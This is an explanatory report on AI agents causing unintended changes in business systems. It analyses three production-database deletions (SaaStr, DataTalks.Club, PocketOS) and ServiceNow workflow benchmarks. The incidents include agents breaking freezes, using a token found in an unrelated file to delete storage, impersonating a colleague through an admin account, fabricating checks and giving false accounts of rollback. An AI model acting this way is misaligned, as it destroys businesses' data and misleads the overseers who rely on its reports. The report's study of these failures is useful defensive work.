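# Unintended changes made by AI agents in business systems: reliability and compliance risks

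## What is an unintended state change?

An unintended state change is a lasting change to a computer system, made by an AI agent, that the person or organisation the agent acted for did not want or had not authorised. Companies now let agents delete records, place orders and move money in live systems, so a mistaken action can do damage even when the request was sensible and nobody has attacked the system.

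In an invented example, a furniture retailer's live order system contains some dummy orders left over from testing, and an employee asks an AI agent to delete them. The agent looks at a few, finds that each has a total of zero, and deletes every order with that total. This removes all 312 dummy orders, but also 41 orders from customers who had paid by gift card, because the shop's software records those totals as zero too. The agent correctly reports that it has removed the test data, but doesn't mention the customer orders.

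An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools over many steps. A tool call is one request from the agent to outside software. The harness is the program that supplies the model with context, runs its tool calls, keeps its state and applies checks. State means everything a system currently stores, including records, settings, running machines and account balances. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the harness, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, treats the two as a single system to test. At the retailer, a single tool call, a database statement, did all the damage. The model chose the wrong rule for identifying test orders, and the harness ran the deletion without requiring anyone's approval.

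### Wrong answers and wrong actions

If the employee had only asked how many test orders there were, the same faulty rule would have produced the answer 353, which is wrong by 41, but the database would not have changed. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this an informational failure: a reader can notice the error and discard the answer. The deletion is an operational failure, whose effects outlast the conversation. The paper adds that an agent that acts on a guess usually leaves no record that it guessed. The retailer's agent never noted that "zero total means test order" was an assumption, so its closing message gave the employee no reason to check.

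An agent's report of what it did can differ from what the system now stores. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome that matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

An agent's later steps can also build on a wrong action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which had an administrator's login to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited through 81 turns for a reply. It kept waiting because it assumed the question had reached the right person, and it never checked. The run ended after 22 minutes with the task unfinished and the account still under the wrong name.

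Some changes affect systems that the agent's owner does not control. Suppose the retailer's software sends every deleted order to a haulage firm as a cancellation. By Tuesday the firm may have sold those delivery slots to someone else, and restoring the retailer's database will not recover them. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example involving tax. An agent that estimates last quarter's revenue only reads data, while one that files the return changes the accounts and submits a legally binding document.

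### Goal, conditions, authorised actions, budget

Wang and colleagues write the specification of a task as

S = (G, I, A, B)

G is the goal, a test on the system's final state. Here, the test is that no dummy orders remain in production. I is the set of invariants, which are conditions that must stay true. In this case, every order that a customer has paid for must stay on file until delivery. A is the set of authorised actions, here reading orders and deleting dummy ones. B is the resource budget, perhaps twenty tool calls and ten minutes.

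The retailer's agent met G in full, but it violated I 41 times and acted outside A, since nobody had authorised it to delete a customer's order. Either violation can occur without the other. If the employee had written "delete every order with a total of zero", the deletion would have been within A and would have violated only I. If the agent had instead deleted the right 312 orders and then shut down an idle staging server to save money, every invariant might have held, but the shutdown would still have been outside A.

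For Wang and colleagues, task completion means only that G holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belongs to A and that the invariants hold. They also accept safe termination, in which the agent stops or hands over to a person as the specification permits. An agent that had noticed delivery addresses on 41 of its "test" orders could have ended that way. The budget offers little protection here, because one statement was enough to make the unintended change. In the chat example, the agent took 98 actions, and only two of them changed anything outside it: the new account name and the misdirected message.

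The difficulty with this scheme in practice is A, because people rarely write it down. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue that an instruction is only an imperfect stand-in for what the user wants, and that listing every constraint would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, therefore let A include whatever the request authorises "explicitly or implicitly". An action is overeager, on their definition, if it lies outside A and either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. (Only the first half concerns changes of state.)

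One of their test scenarios resembles the retailer's case. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they show deleted the password file. Because the rubbish was gone, a check of the goal alone would have recorded a success.

The scope of implicit authorisation is debatable. Few people would say that "clear out the test orders" covers a paid order for a sofa, but two employees of the same firm might disagree about whether it covers a five-year-old unpaid order with no delivery address. Invariants are easier to settle in advance because they describe the business rather than a particular request.

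### Six kinds of unintended change

It helps to sort these changes by what went wrong with the action. The examples below all come from the same invented retailer.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent cancels the order of a different customer with the same name. |
| Excessive scope | Asked to remove dummy orders, the agent deletes every order with a zero total. |
| Wrong amount | The agent refunds £500 where the customer was due £50. |
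| Duplicate | A refund goes through, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent sends the refund again. |
| Unauthorised action | Asked to recommend a timber supplier, the agent places an order with one. |
| Hidden side effect | The agent corrects an order's status, and the system emails the customer a false delivery date. |

Wrong targets and wrong amounts often result from incomplete requests. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of "give Sarah a bonus", which does not specify which Sarah or how much. An agent that fills in these details itself makes a decision that belonged to the user. An amount can also be wrong because it breaks a rule that was not in the request. Ang and colleagues describe an expenses agent that might claim the full cost of a steak dinner when tax law lets the business deduct only half.

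A change has excessive scope when it covers the intended target but also affects other things. Jones and colleagues asked an agent to set up one restricted account on a computer, and it switched on password logins for the whole machine. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a catalogue of AI failures, compiled by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent told to "get rid of" one record deletes the entire table. The same catalogue includes an example of an unauthorised action, in which a personnel agent dismisses an employee when the manager only wanted advice on poor performance.

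Duplicates and hidden side effects are harder to spot because each action can look correct by itself. Either of the two refunds would have been fine alone. Programmers usually guard against repeats with an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the receiving software recognises a second copy and does not carry it out. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes each request afresh. The retry may therefore differ from the original, and a key derived from the original may not match.

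Hidden side effects often come from business rules, which are code in a business system that runs automatically when a record changes. Ang and colleagues trace how one web request can start background jobs, call outside services, write files and alter a database. The agent that sent the request may not see any of this. Checking each tool call against A will therefore miss a good share of duplicates and side effects. Checking an invariant such as "one refund per returned item" would catch a duplicate refund.

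The kinds overlap, and the retailer's deletion is both excessive in scope and unauthorised.

### What can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions by how fully they can be undone. An action is reversible if another action can restore the exact previous state. Creating a file is reversible, for example, because the file can be deleted. An action is compensable if it can't be exactly reversed but a further action can lead to an acceptable state, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a ticket for a fee. An action is irreversible if nothing can offset it, or only at prohibitive cost. The paper's examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup. The idea of compensation goes back to database research in the 1980s, particularly the "saga", a long transaction in which each step has a compensating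 step.

An action's grade depends on its circumstances, so the tool's name alone is not enough to determine it. The retailer's deletion is reversible if a good backup exists and irreversible if none does. Even the settled payment's grade is debatable, because the payment is compensable if the recipient is willing to send the money back.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a finer scale with five classes. Like Zhai and colleagues, they keep a separate class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. What they add is a class for changes that are hard to recover from, where repair needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Rebuilding 41 orders from payment records and customers' emails would belong there. They also set three requirements for exact restoration:

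- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The party that acted already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The haulage firm's cancelled slots fail the last of these, however good the backup.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state, which can also erase later changes that should be kept. If the retailer notices the loss on Tuesday and restores Monday morning's copy, it recovers the 41 orders but loses every order placed since Monday morning. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. When somebody had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the whole earlier version erased the later edit in all eight trials. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created returned the database exactly to its original state but also destroyed a row added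 afterwards.

Compensation offsets an earlier action with a new one instead of erasing it, as when a refund offsets a payment. The retailer might re-enter the orders, book new delivery slots and send vouchers to the customers it kept waiting. The expense and annoyance remain, so a change that can be compensated for can still be serious.

An action's blast radius is how much that single action can affect. The agent's statement could have deleted every order in production, and it deleted 353. Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. If the agent's login had been able to delete only orders marked as tests, the same reasoning mistake would not have deleted customers' orders. Blast radius and reversibility vary independently. A single payment to the wrong person affects very little but may be impossible to recover,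 while a firm with a recent backup can restore an entire deleted table.

### Attacks, bugs and honest mistakes

Unintended changes can occur without an attacker or an agent with hostile aims. In prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, an outsider deliberately causes harm by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish scheming and sabotage, where a model pursues goals that diverge from the user's, from overeagerness, where it pursues the user's goal by taking steps that a reasonable user would not expect. Developers now report overeagerness in the system cards they publish with new models. For example, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to another machine to restart a job that the user had only asked it to keep alive.

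Unintended changes are harder to separate from attacks than these definitions suggest. A colleague's old note in a customer record, such as "delete after migration", can mislead an agent in much the same way as a planted instruction, even though the colleague meant no harm. Qu and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their subject, but they include "prompt injection compliance" among the types of overeager action they used to build their tests.

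Researchers also disagree about whether to include plain errors. Jones and colleagues exclude them because they want to study agents that deliberately do the wrong thing after misreading the request. If an agent understands that it should keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save, they consider that a mistake that better models will probably stop making. This boundary is reasonable for safety research, but both cases count as unintended state changes because the business loses the file either way.

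An ordinary software bug is a defect in code that people wrote, and correcting the faulty line usually ends the problem. When an agent makes an unintended change, all the conventional software may have worked as designed. The retailer's database correctly executed the statement it received, but the agent had chosen the wrong statement, and it might have chosen a different one for the same request on another day.

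But the harness is ordinary software too, and it has bugs. If it resends a request after a timeout without telling the model, the customer gets two refunds without any error by the model. In some of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the harness issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Engineers could disagree even about the opening case. One would blame the agent for assuming that a zero total meant a test order. Another would blame the shop's software for recording a paid order as zero, and would want that fixed before the next clean-up.

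## How do agents damage live infrastructure?

Three companies have publicly described how an agent deleted a live database: SaaStr in July 2025, DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and PocketOS in April 2026. Nobody had asked any of the three agents to delete production data. All three companies recovered their data, though two waited a day or more while a hosting provider found a copy. Most of the evidence comes from the founders, and press reports contradict it in places.

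### SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. After more than a week of work, the app's database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. Hackaday (2025) reported that a file of standing instructions, replit.md, contained the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". A second rule required the agent to show every proposed change first. Many software firms also enforce a freeze through a setting in the release system, which then rejects new changes. On Replit the freeze existed only as written instructions, and SaaStr later wrote that enforcing a true freeze there was impossible.

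According to SaaStr, the agent ran some database queries that returned nothing and then ran destructive commands. Hackaday identifies the command that deleted the data as a database "push", which changes a database's structure to match the one described in the code and can delete existing tables in the process. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so a command from a development session reached production. SaaStr says it had never imagined that development and production shared a database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that an agent in development had deleted production data.

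SaaStr doesn't explain why the queries returned nothing. If they were sent to the wrong place, the push destroyed a healthy database. If something had already emptied the tables, the push was only part of the cause.

The agent's messages made matters worse. It first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login. When he asked whether it had deleted everything without permission, it said yes. It then said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin posted on 19 July that he had tried the rollback and it had worked.

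He could have learned this from Replit's "quick start" guide, which, as The Stack pointed out, described rollback as covering database changes. According to TechTarget, Masad attributed the agent's false answer to its lack of access to the proper internal documentation. That answer could have harmed SaaStr as much as the deletion, since a user who believed it would have had no reason to try the button that restored the data. On 23 July, Hackaday still reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost.

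The often-repeated claim that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze is less certain. SaaStr makes this claim, but in The Register's report, his remark about the eleven warnings follows a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The freeze itself is not in doubt, and Lemkin reported that the agent broke it again on 20 July, seconds after he had posted about the problem.

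### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The second incident depends on a detail of Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from written descriptions. An engineer lists the servers, networks and databases that a system should have, and Terraform asks the cloud provider to create them. It then records what it has created in a state file, which links each entry in the description to a real resource, such as one particular database at Amazon. (This file is only Terraform's own record, and so much narrower than the state of the whole system.) Three commands rely on it:

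- `terraform plan` compares the description with the recorded resources and lists the changes needed.
- `terraform apply` makes those changes.
- `terraform destroy` deletes the resources recorded in the state file.

If the state file is missing, Terraform acts as though no resources exist and proposes to create them all again. If somebody replaces the file with another, the same `terraform destroy` command deletes different resources.

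Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, teaches Terraform in his courses. He described the incident in his newsletter (*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*) and in an interview with Rootly (*Hey Claude, where's my database?*). At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, he began adding a new website to the Terraform project that already ran his course platform. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, but he refused because sharing a network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

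He was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources where he had expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so it was already applying the plan while he wondered about the number. He stopped it, but his account already contained some duplicates of resources the platform was using.

Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old. The agent unpacked the archive, and Grigorev didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the one created that evening.

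When some of the duplicates would not delete cleanly, the agent wrote that it would use `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". That would have been reasonable with the evening's state file in place. But Terraform was using the old file, which described the live course platform accurately enough for the command to find and delete its database, its network, its load balancers and the cluster of machines that ran it.

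Grigorev's two accounts differ on how far he consented to the command. In the newsletter, the agent announces it and he doesn't stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests it and he thinks, "Let's nuke it". In both versions he saw the command before it ran, but his review didn't prevent the damage because he made the same mistake as the agent about what the command would delete.

He was calm at first because he knew Amazon made a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. The event log listed the latest one, but it would not open. Deleting the database had also deleted its automated snapshots. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's staff replied within 40 minutes. They found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.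 Without the snapshot he would have lost two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings, and he had already begun planning how to finish the course in progress without them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The day after the incident, its founder, Jer Crane, published a long post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He had been using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Railway hosted both the staging and the production systems.

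On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing what Crane calls a routine task in staging when it found that its login details didn't match the ones the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. To do that it needed an API token, a key that lets one program give instructions to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave full control of everything in his Railway account.

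The agent then sent one request, consisting of the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identification number. Nothing in the request indicated whether the volume belonged to staging or production. It held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. On Railway's website the same action had a 48-hour delay during which a customer could cancel it, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once. (Railway has since added the delay there too.)

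Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

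Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion, but disagrees with Crane on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups were deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. This difference did not matter to Crane that weekend, because he could neither see nor restore those copies.

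Press accounts vary further:

- **Date.** Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, places the deletion on Saturday. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April.
- **Task.** Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that PocketOS gave the agent access to production code, which it deleted. In Crane's account the agent was working in staging, found the token for itself and deleted data.
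- **Length.** OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, mentions a 30-hour outage. Crane's 30 hours were the time he had spent waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were already working again from the old copy.
- **Recovery.** Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. That counts from the moment its chief executive, Jake Cooper, made contact with Crane on Sunday, two days after the deletion.

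Crane's post is inconsistent about Cooper's response. It quotes Cooper's reply to Crane's first public message, but Crane later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

It is also unclear how complete the recovery was. Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as recovered "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) describes a more recent backup, which would lack anything entered after Railway made it. The rental firms had also spent a weekend working from the three-month-old copy, so somebody presumably had to merge their entries from that weekend with the recovered data.

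### The common sequence

The three incidents follow much the same course.

| Step | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Database queries returned nothing | Some duplicates would not delete | Login details did not match |
| Unchecked assumption | Unclear | The state file listed only duplicates | The deletion would affect only staging |
| Valid credential | The agent's normal database access | Grigorev's Amazon access | A token made for managing domains |
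| Destructive call | Database push | `terraform destroy` | `volumeDelete` |
| Backups | Survived, though the agent denied it | Visible snapshots deleted | Accessible recent backups deleted |

In each case, the agent hit an obstacle and then turned to a more drastic method. Grigorev's agent had been deleting resources one at a time, which was slow but limited each mistake to one resource. When that stopped working, it chose a command that deleted everything at once. The PocketOS agent needed working login details for staging and ended up deleting storage.

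Checking the assumption would have taken little effort. Terraform can list what a `destroy` would remove without removing it, and the course database would have been on that list. At PocketOS, someone could have looked up which system was using the volume before deleting it.

The agents' requests raised no alarm because they came with valid credentials. Railway's software treated the agent's request like one from a company's own deployment script because the token was genuine. Amazon likewise received a proper instruction from an authorised account. Defences designed to detect stolen passwords or malformed requests would not have flagged either one.

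A copy that the agent's commands had not destroyed saved the data in all three cases. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the customer could not reach that copy, so neither case met Waghmare and Sufi's second condition for exact restoration, that the party which made the change can also reverse it without help. Grigorev's data survived because Amazon kept a hidden snapshot that he did not know about.

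Many engineers attribute these incidents to ordinary carelessness. Several of Hackaday's readers said that nobody should let any developer, human or machine, experiment on a live database, and that anyone without backups deserved the result. Grigorev largely agrees about his own case and blames himself. Crane, replying to critics quoted by PC Gamer, admitted that keeping a production key on his computer had been a mistake. An employee with the same token could also have deleted the volume by mistake.

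Weak permissions made both losses possible, but the agents also took steps that a person might not have taken. Grigorev says that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run `destroy`, because he knew exactly what that would do. The agent did these as separate steps, and he was watching only the second. At PocketOS, an employee with a login problem in staging would probably have asked a colleague for the right password before searching unrelated files for another key.

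Three cases are too few to show how often this sequence occurs. They also became well known because the founders wrote about them at length and the details were startling. When an agent makes the same assumption but lacks a powerful token, it gets an error message, and the failure usually goes unreported.

### Why written instructions did not stop the agents

All three agents had instructions that forbade, or seemed to forbid, what they did. The harness includes such instructions in the text it gives the model. They make some actions less likely, but the database or cloud service that carries out an action never receives them. Railway checked the token but did not receive Cursor's rules, which Crane describes as "advisory, not enforcing".

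An agent can also break a rule while following a plan that appears to comply with it. Grigorev's agent had instructions to leave production alone, and it gave a reason for running `terraform destroy` that concerned only the duplicate resources. But it was wrong about which resources were production. Repeating the instruction more forcefully would not have helped, because the error was in the state file.

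The wording of instructions also leaves gaps. The PocketOS agent later quoted a rule from its instructions that banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a Railway volume. A careful person would see that the rule's purpose applied even more strongly to a database. The agent made that comparison only when Crane asked it to explain the deletion.

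The SaaStr case is harder to explain in either of these ways. The rule "No more changes" covered every change, so the agent could have obeyed it without knowing which database was live. The agent had been given the rule but ran the command anyway, and the published accounts give no good reason why.

Stronger controls can fail as well. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading. The fault was in the harness, so a more obedient model would only have hidden it.

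Written rules can still be useful despite these failures. Agents may obey them thousands of times for every failure that reaches the news, and that ratio can't be estimated from these incidents.

### What a "confession" is worth

Press coverage of two of the incidents focused on what the agents wrote afterwards. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, at his request, rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. The PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated, which Crane presented as the agent "on the record, in writing".

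A language model explains its actions the same way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It has no record of why it chose an earlier action, apart from any reasoning still in that conversation. Writing about the PocketOS message, Live Science similarly notes that such systems tend to write what will placate the user. The explanation can also change between attempts. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time a user asks the same question.

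How Lemkin questioned the agent also matters. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained the whole confession, so the agent only had to agree. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, criticises Lemkin for pressing the agent so hard that he had it write an apology to Replit's support staff. Tom's Hardware dates an apology email of this kind to the day before Lemkin discovered the deletion, and reports that he found lies or half-truths in it.

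Replit's agent gave two incompatible accounts of the empty database and made a false statement about rollback. Its admission that it deleted the data is credible mainly because Masad confirmed the deletion. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion. That is possible, but a model would write much the same first message if the earlier command were no longer in its context. Masad's point about the missing documentation suggests that the agent lacked information about rollback, and language models often make confident guesses when they lack information.

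Some claims in the PocketOS message are better supported than others. The agent wrote that it had run a destructive action without being asked, and Railway's account supports this. It also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, which a session log could confirm or refute. Finally, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, since it was working in staging, but the message is the only evidence for it. The agent may never have distinguished between the two environments. The PocketOS entry in the second row of the table therefore rests on weaker evidence than the DataTalks.Club entry.

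Grigorev's agent gave its reason before it acted. That reason was also generated text and may not fully reflect how the model arrived at the command. But the agent wrote it without an angry customer asking for an apology, and early enough that it could influence what the agent did next. The reason also fits the evidence of the swapped state file, which explains why a command meant to remove duplicates removed the live platform.

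Taking an agent's confession at face value can lead to the wrong fix. If the agent caused the damage by breaking its rules, the obvious remedy is a stricter rule. Crane featured the confession most prominently, but most of the changes he demanded were to Railway's software: tokens with narrower permissions, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and backups stored elsewhere.

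## How does one change spread through a workflow?

At SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a single destructive command caused most of the damage. A small edit to one record can also cause problems far from that record. Business software may respond by changing other records. The agent may then plan its next steps based on a mistaken belief about what those records contain, and pass that belief to another agent. Researchers have observed all of this in tests, but there is much less evidence from working companies.

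### Business rules and workflows

Many large organisations run their internal services on a platform such as ServiceNow, which stores records of staff, equipment, support requests and more in linked tables. Each customer adds its own business rules and workflows. Both start when a record changes, but a workflow can run through several steps and involve other systems.

Most of these reactions are harmless record-keeping. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints part of the audit log from one update to an incident, ServiceNow's term for a reported fault. That update produced 88 log entries in four tables, covering the incident, its service deadlines and performance measurements. An agent normally doesn't see these entries. Its tool returns only a message that the update succeeded, and perhaps a copy of the incident.

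In the paper's main example, two workflows interact badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee has security clearance 3 and three pieces of equipment. An agent has to assign the employee two more laptops. Each requires clearance 3, so both assignments look permissible.

1. The agent assigns the first laptop, and the employee now has four items.
2. A workflow lowers the clearance of anybody with more than three items, so the employee drops to clearance 2.
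3. The lower clearance starts another workflow, which takes away any equipment that the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The new laptop goes, along with any older item that requires clearance 3.
4. The agent assigns the second laptop, although the employee no longer has the clearance for it.

The tool reports success both times because both assignments went through. The agent would tell its user that the employee has two new laptops, but the employee now also has a lower clearance and may have lost equipment they were using that morning. A careful reader of the tool's responses would have no reason to suspect this.

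### Results from World of Workflows

Gupta and colleagues built their test on a free developer copy of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In 50 of the test's 234 tasks, an agent must carry out a request that takes about 13 actions without violating a constraint, such as "a user should not be assigned more than 3 active incidents". The researchers designed these tasks so that hidden workflows would cause a violation. They tested each model both with the tool responses alone and with an added audit log that listed every changed field with its old and new values.

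| Model | Completed, no log | Completed without a violation, no log | Completed, with log | Completed without a violation, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the log, Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 19 of the 50 tasks but broke a constraint in 16 of those. A test that checked only the goal would have counted all 19 as successes. The log helped every model. Sonnet improved the most, from two tasks completed without breaking a constraint to 15, while its cost per task doubled to $3.60.

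Most attempts still failed when the log was available. The agents lost track of users and incidents whose details kept changing, and they rarely tried to reverse a violation. Some tasks were impossible under the constraints. Agents were told to report these, but none of the models correctly identified one.

In another 50 tasks, the model read a finished sequence of actions and had to name the broken constraint and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 did this correctly 4% of the time from tool responses and 42% with the log. For sequences with only one violation, the log raised the success rates of the four models tested on that subset from 10–20% to 70–80%. Sequences with several violations were harder, possibly because their logs were so long, averaging about 109,000 tokens (words or parts of words), twice as many as for a single violation.

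These percentages measure how agents perform when a task contains a trap, and they can't show how often ordinary office work contains one. The 50 action tasks come from only ten templates with five variations each, and GPT-5.1's 2% represents a single task. The instructions required agents to follow the requested order of steps closely, which left them less room to find a safer route. All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

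### Predicting the effects in advance

An agent can learn about a side effect from an audit log only after it has happened. To avoid the laptop problem, the agent would have to predict the drop in clearance before making the first assignment. Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, using somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the team works at ServiceNow.

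They scored each prediction by its overlap with the real changes:

IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

P is the set of changes the model predicted, and T is the set that occurred. A perfect prediction scores 1. If a model predicts two changes, one of them correctly, and five changes occur, its score is 1/6.

The researchers' own test let them control what each model knew. Models that had not seen the business rules did reasonably well on the table that the agent was editing, scoring 0.56 to 0.60. On effects that a rule carried into other tables, Opus 4.6 scored 0.04 and every other model scored zero, even though the scoring accepted the right table and field with the wrong value. When the researchers supplied the rules, the leading models' scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.69. Agents that looked up the rules themselves did almost as well.

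So the models could follow much of a chain once they had read the rules, but they could not guess a company's own rules. Long chains remained difficult even with full information. In two runs the researchers examined by hand, the model predicted 75–85% of the effects of the first two rules but only 4–11% of the effects of rules late in the sequence. It also tended to assume that a rule would change one record when it actually looped through many.

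The same team repeated the prediction tasks from *World of Workflows*. Without looking anything up, Opus 4.6 scored 0.40 when predicting the effects of one action and 0.11 by the fifth action in a series. Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 4.5 on single actions. These prediction scores don't measure how often the newer models would break a constraint while acting.

Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, set up a smaller ServiceNow system with 25 rules and published all of them. One chain starts when somebody edits the quantity on an order line:

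- The system recalculates the line's total as quantity × unit cost.
- If that total exceeds 1,000, the system copies it into the total for the whole request.
- If the request's total exceeds 1,000, the system marks the request as approved.
- The change to "approved" creates a new approval record.

An agent that corrected a quantity from 3 to 5 could therefore approve a purchase without calling an approval tool. A real firm would more likely require extra approval for a larger order, but the mechanism would be the same. The cause would also be hard to find afterwards, because the platform's audit log recorded that a field had changed but not which rule had changed it, and had no entries for new records. The researchers had to write a second copy of the rules outside the platform to trace each effect to its source.

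Companies also change their rules. Mishra and colleagues let three models learn the system by experimenting, then altered one rule, added another and removed a third without announcing it. All three models learned the altered and new rules, but none dropped the removed rule, which had recalculated the line total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro edited the relevant fields eight times and got an empty total each time. It also read the list of active rules 35 times after the rule had been taken off it, yet kept the rule in its notes at full confidence. An agent relying on those notes would change a quantity and expect the system to recalculate the total.

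### How a false belief spreads within a run

Wang and colleagues studied how an early error reaches the end of a run. They took 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections and traced each failure back to its earliest cause. In 88 of the runs, agents were trying to answer research questions, and most of the others involved programming. No run changed a shared or outside system, so the study concerns how agents reason and communicate and provides no direct evidence about damage to business records.

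The error usually entered early. In the question-answering runs, the median starting point was 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 40 of the 95 runs, the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 25, it made something up, such as reporting a check it had never performed. In ten more, it misread or dropped observations.

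In 68 runs (72%), the agents had produced or received evidence against the false belief before the failure. They acted on it in only seven runs. In 41, they had the evidence in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19 runs, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

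An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. For the same reason, restoring the agent's own saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs.

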